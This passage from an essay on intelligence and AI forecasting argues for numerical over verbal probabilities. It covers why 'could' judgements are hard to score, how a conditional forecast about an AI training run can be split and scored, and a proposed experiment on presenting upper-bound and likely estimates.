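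This means the original percentages contained information that verbal categories would have thrown away. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so it is less certain that anyone can be as precise about AI in 2030. But verbal categories could lose important information even when forecasts of rare dangers are rough. The American scale's lowest grade, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. In the preparation example, an official given only that phrase could not tell whether preparing was worth five times its cost or only just worth it.

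In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017), national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. This counts against the common objection that numbers encourage rash decisions by making guesses look scientific. But when participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among those who forecast badly. Agencies that adopt numbers would therefore need to train their analysts and track their accuracy.

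Adding a number to a vague phrase may not be enough to prevent misreading. Juanchich and Sirota found that combining words and numbers made people less inclined to pick extreme sea levels for predictions of low or medium probability. But no format they tried consistently closed the gap between how often an outcome occurred in the projections and how probable people thought it was. They advised forecasters to state whether a figure is a minimum or a maximum. Teigen's review also cites a recommendation to put the number before the phrase.

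### Scoring a "could"

A forecast that something "could" happen is hard to score because it is confirmed if the event happens but not refuted if it doesn't. Smith noted that calling something "possible" implies no probability, and doubted that such a judgement deserves much credit when it comes true, because so many things are possible.

Readers still give forecasters credit for calling an event possible if it then happens. In his lecture, Teigen described two forecasters who discussed whether the oil price would reach $20. One called it possible and the other said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds of the people asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When a different group learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first had been more right. The forecaster who seemed to give the event a lower chance got more credit, apparently because "possible"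 pointed toward the event happening.

Smith's defence of US estimates has a related weakness. He listed important Soviet weapons, showed that analysts had predicted them, and concluded that no major system in the previous fifteen or twenty years had appeared without warning. His list includes only weapons that appeared and omits those that analysts said the USSR could build but never saw, so an agency that predicted every conceivable weapon would also pass his test.

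An estimate that a country could build something can still be wrong, but this is hard to prove. In October 1953 the agencies said that the USSR could develop a surface-to-air missile of its own design by 1955. The first unit equipped with one entered service in 1958 or early 1959. Perhaps the estimated date was too early, or the USSR could have moved faster but chose not to, since its first surface-to-air missiles used a German design. An estimate that a country could not build something by a given date is much easier to test. In 1957 the agencies said the USSR could not have a defence against ballistic missiles by 1962. A working system in 1961 would have proved them wrong, but Moscow's did not begin operating until 1968.

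Stating an estimate's conditions helps only if those conditions are met. In 1999, the National Intelligence Council thought Iraq could be ready to launch a Taepo Dong-2 within months of buying one from North Korea, or could test an ICBM by the middle of the next decade if it bought only the engines. The Council did not say how likely either purchase was. Iraq tested no such missile, so its record can't show whether those times were right.

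A forecaster can fix most of this by stating the date, the conditions, the probability that the conditions will be met, and the probability of the outcome if they are. In the first worked example, "the developer could train a 1.7e27 model" would become three forecasts for a stated deadline: a 10% chance that the developer tries, a 70% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 7% chance that it tries and succeeds.

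One common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | No attempt | Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an attempt | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 70% chance of success if attempted | Not scored | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 7% chance overall | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.86 |

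A capability estimate can be scored only if someone makes the attempt. If an agency made 100 forecasts that each gave a 10% chance of an attempt, and that figure was right, about ten of the capability estimates could be scored. That would be enough to reveal a large bias but not a small one. The agency would also have to say in advance what evidence would settle each question. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a forecast about a 1.7e27 FLOP training run might remain unresolved even after the run had finished.

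### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested two-tier assessments directly, in AI or any other field. Such a test would compare readers who received an upper-bound estimate, a likely estimate or both, and check which group understood the danger best or made the best decisions.

The closest substitute for direct evidence is a survey about sea level rise. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read that global warming would raise the sea by about four feet. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. Those who saw the full range trusted scientists more and thought the problem more serious. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, reported that the share of people with high trust was 7.9 percentage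 points higher in this group.

Giving only the worst case along with the likely figure did not increase trust. The full range also stopped increasing trust when the researchers added that storms would make the damage worse in ways nobody could predict. These results favour publishing the likely figure with both ends of the range rather than with the worst case alone. But trusting a forecast is different from understanding it, and the experiment did not ask people to decide how much to spend on a sea wall. The forecast was also about the sea, which makes no choices, so the range did not mix what an actor can do with what it will choose to do.

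A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give four groups different descriptions of the actor in the preparation example: a "could" statement, a "likely" forecast, both together, or an overall probability with its two parts. In each group, the true chance would be 3% for half the people and 0.6% for the other half. Everyone would estimate the danger and decide whether to pay 10. If as many people in a group paid at 0.6% as at 3%, that group's description of the danger would have failed.
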